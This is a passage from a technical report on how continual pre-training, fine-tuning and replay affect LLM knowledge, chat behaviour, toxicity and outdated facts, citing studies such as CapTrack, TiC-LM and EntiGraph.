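| MMLU accuracy | 46.5% | 46.6% | 49.1% |
| Truthfulness score, English | 39.0 | 44.6 | 40.2 |
| Chinese prompts answered in Chinese | 79% | 1% | 84% |
| Repeated four-token sequences, Chinese prompts | 80% | 10% | 55% |
| Toxic answers, Chinese prompts | 24.8% | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| Toxic answers, English prompts | 20.3% | 0.03% | 0.05% |

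The training did not lower the model's MMLU score, but it erased almost four fifths of the truthfulness the model had gained over the base model. The model's Chinese answers also became repetitive and sometimes toxic, while its English answers remained almost free of toxicity.

Some of the poor behaviour in Chinese may predate the model's training to answer in that language. The original chat model answered nearly all Chinese prompts in English, the language in which it behaved best, so the training may have exposed weaknesses it already had.

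Li and Lee also tried freezing parts of the model or training only adapters. With LoRA adapters at the original learning rate, toxicity on Chinese prompts was 0.8%, but the model answered 29% of Chinese prompts in Chinese. At ten times the learning rate, it answered 91% of them in Chinese, and toxicity rose to 8%. The gentler settings seem to have preserved behaviour mainly by changing the model less. They did not measure refusals.

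Newer work tests many more kinds of behaviour, though after fine-tuning and not after continual pre-training. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, tested seven chat models of 4 to 80 billion parameters after legal or medical fine-tuning. They used 28 benchmarks to measure what the models could do, what they did by default and how reliably they followed instructions. After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model looked stable on knowledge (+0.4%) and instruction following (+0.7%), but its score on multilingual tests fell by 16.4%. (All these percentages are relative to the original model's score.)

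Fine-tuning on instructions and answers did the most damage in CapTrack. In the legal experiments, Llama models lost 13.5% on instruction following and 16.6% on keeping track of a conversation over several turns. Gemma models refused harmless requests that lacked some detail much more often, and their compliance with them fell by 54.9%. Llama models refused fewer unsafe requests after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. Qwen models were more stable on most measures, and larger models were not consistently safer than smaller ones.

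CapTrack's fine-tuning sets held 60,000 instruction examples and 126,000 preference examples, so its figures can't be used to predict the effect of training on billions of tokens of raw text. They can show a developer which behaviours to measure. Of the 13 earlier studies of forgetting that Thede and colleagues compare, only two concern continual pre-training, and neither covers refusals or instruction following.

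### Whether replaying pre-training text restores chat behaviour

Ordinary replay is unlikely to restore this behaviour. A model trained only on pre-training text is a base model, and the base model in Li and Lee's table was the most repetitive and the most toxic. Replayed documents can preserve the knowledge and language that the chat model also needs. But they contain few examples of a model refusing a dangerous request or keeping an earlier promise in a conversation, so training on them does little to preserve those habits.

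*When to Review* reports the closest direct test, on a three-billion-parameter chat model. Its conflicting results for uniform and scheduled replay can't settle the question for an eight-billion-parameter model, and it didn't test refusals.

Mixing in instruction examples may not be enough either if they don't match the behaviour the developer wants to keep. In models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, Thede and colleagues replaced legal fine-tuning data with Tulu 3, a large public collection of general instructions and preferences. Forgetting did not fall consistently. The models kept more of the content of their answers than after legal training, but refused fewer unsafe requests.

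Updating the base model and then repeating the chat training is still the safer option, and CapTrack offers some indirect support for it. When preference training followed instruction fine-tuning, Llama's loss in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, although some problems with long conversations remained. However, an outside developer usually lacks the original company's chat data, so the result will be a new chat model that behaves differently from the original and needs its own tests of refusals and conversation. Chen and colleagues describe their recipe as one for base models and list chat ability and human alignment among the things still to examine.

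### Repeated updates and outdated facts

Replay can also preserve outdated facts that the update was meant to replace. Suppose old documents name one person as head of a company and new documents name another. If the fact comes up equally often in both, and nothing in the surrounding text indicates the date, the next-token loss is lowest when the model gives the new name a probability of 1 − r, where r is the replay share. That probability is 90% with 10% replay and 50% with 50% replay.

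*TiC-LM* tests this in three-billion-parameter models over 113 monthly updates. It assesses what the models learned under each replay rule by measuring their loss on several kinds of dated text. For Wikipedia, it counts only the loss on proper nouns, in both changed and unchanged passages. It also uses accepted answers from question-and-answer sites and the manuals for successive versions of the programming libraries NumPy and PyTorch.

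The table shows loss on text from about the same time as the latest update, compared with a model retrained from scratch on all the months. Lower is better, and all the runs used 440 billion tokens:

| Test text | No replay | Half replay | Equal shares for all months |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | −0.011 | 0.007 | 0.044 |
| Wikipedia, changed facts | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| Wikipedia, unchanged facts | 0.031 | 0.027 | 0.028 |
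| Stack Overflow (programming) | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 |
| PyTorch manuals | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 |
| NumPy manuals | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Mathematics questions | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 |

Replay hindered learning most where the subject changes quickly. With equal shares for all months, perplexity on current PyTorch manuals was about 13% higher than without replay. PyTorch appeared in 2016, so the earliest crawls contain nothing about it, and many later crawls describe outdated versions. NumPy dates from 1995 and mathematics changes slowly, so old pages on both remain useful, and replay improved the results. On Wikipedia facts that had changed, half replay made little difference, while equal shares clearly made results worse.

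A single replay share for the whole web therefore can't suit every subject. A developer could replay old mathematics freely but filter out old software manuals or replace them with current ones. For future work, *TiC-LM* suggests adding dates to training documents and keeping only the most useful or distinctive old text. Dates would give the model a way to learn both names in the example above without confusing them.

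The model trained without replay improved on standard benchmarks even though its loss on old web pages had clearly risen. Its average over 22 tests rose from 48.5% after the first month to 49.6% after all the updates. With half replay, the final average was 50.1%, only 0.5 points higher, and repeat runs varied by about 0.3 points.

Model size made much less difference than replay. In shorter runs of 220 billion tokens, the extra loss on older crawls was 0.079 for a one-billion-parameter model and 0.072 for a three-billion-parameter one. Using replay for half the training data cut the larger model's figure to 0.024. The experiments don't reach eight billion parameters, and they measure the dated subjects only by loss because accuracy was too noisy. A low loss on a PyTorch manual doesn't guarantee that the model will recommend the current function when asked.

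### Teaching Llama 3 8B a small library

Some updates involve a few hundred documents instead of a monthly web crawl. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) taught Llama 3 8B the contents of 265 articles and short books, only 1.3 million tokens. Training directly on the texts worked poorly, because a model must usually be trained on many phrasings of a fact before it can use it.

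Their method, EntiGraph, produces those variations with a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo. The model first lists the people, places and ideas in each text, then writes new passages about how pairs and triples of them are related, with the source text in its prompt to limit invention. This turned the 1.3 million tokens into 455 million, about 350 times as many.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that each training step used a batch of either synthetic text or RedPajama, a public pre-training collection, with a 10% chance of RedPajama. One pass over the synthetic text therefore included about 50 million tokens of proxy replay. Because replay came in whole batches, the model sometimes trained for many steps on synthetic text alone. Any given run of 30 steps had a 4% chance of including no replay.

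Yang and colleagues tested the model on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the texts, without giving it access to the texts. Training on the synthetic text improved accuracy 80% as much as having the documents at hand would have. Each doubling of the number of synthetic tokens raised accuracy by about the same amount. Training on simple paraphrases of the texts did much worse. After instruction tuning, the model could also summarise the books from their titles and authors.

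These results measure knowledge of the library, so they can't show how much of Llama 3's general ability survived with 10% replay. For their comparison run on the original texts, the researchers chose 10% replay and four passes based on accuracy on questions about the books, which doesn't tell us about general ability either. A developer who adopts the recipe should test general abilities before and after training, and compare at least two replay shares.

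For facts that change often, it may be better to keep the documents outside the model and retrieve the relevant passages for each question. Replacing a document then updates the facts available to the model without overwriting anything in its weights. Yang and colleagues found that continual pre-training and retrieval work together, as the EntiGraph model did better than the base model when both used retrieval. A developer could train on the stable part of a library and use retrieval for the part that will soon be out of date.
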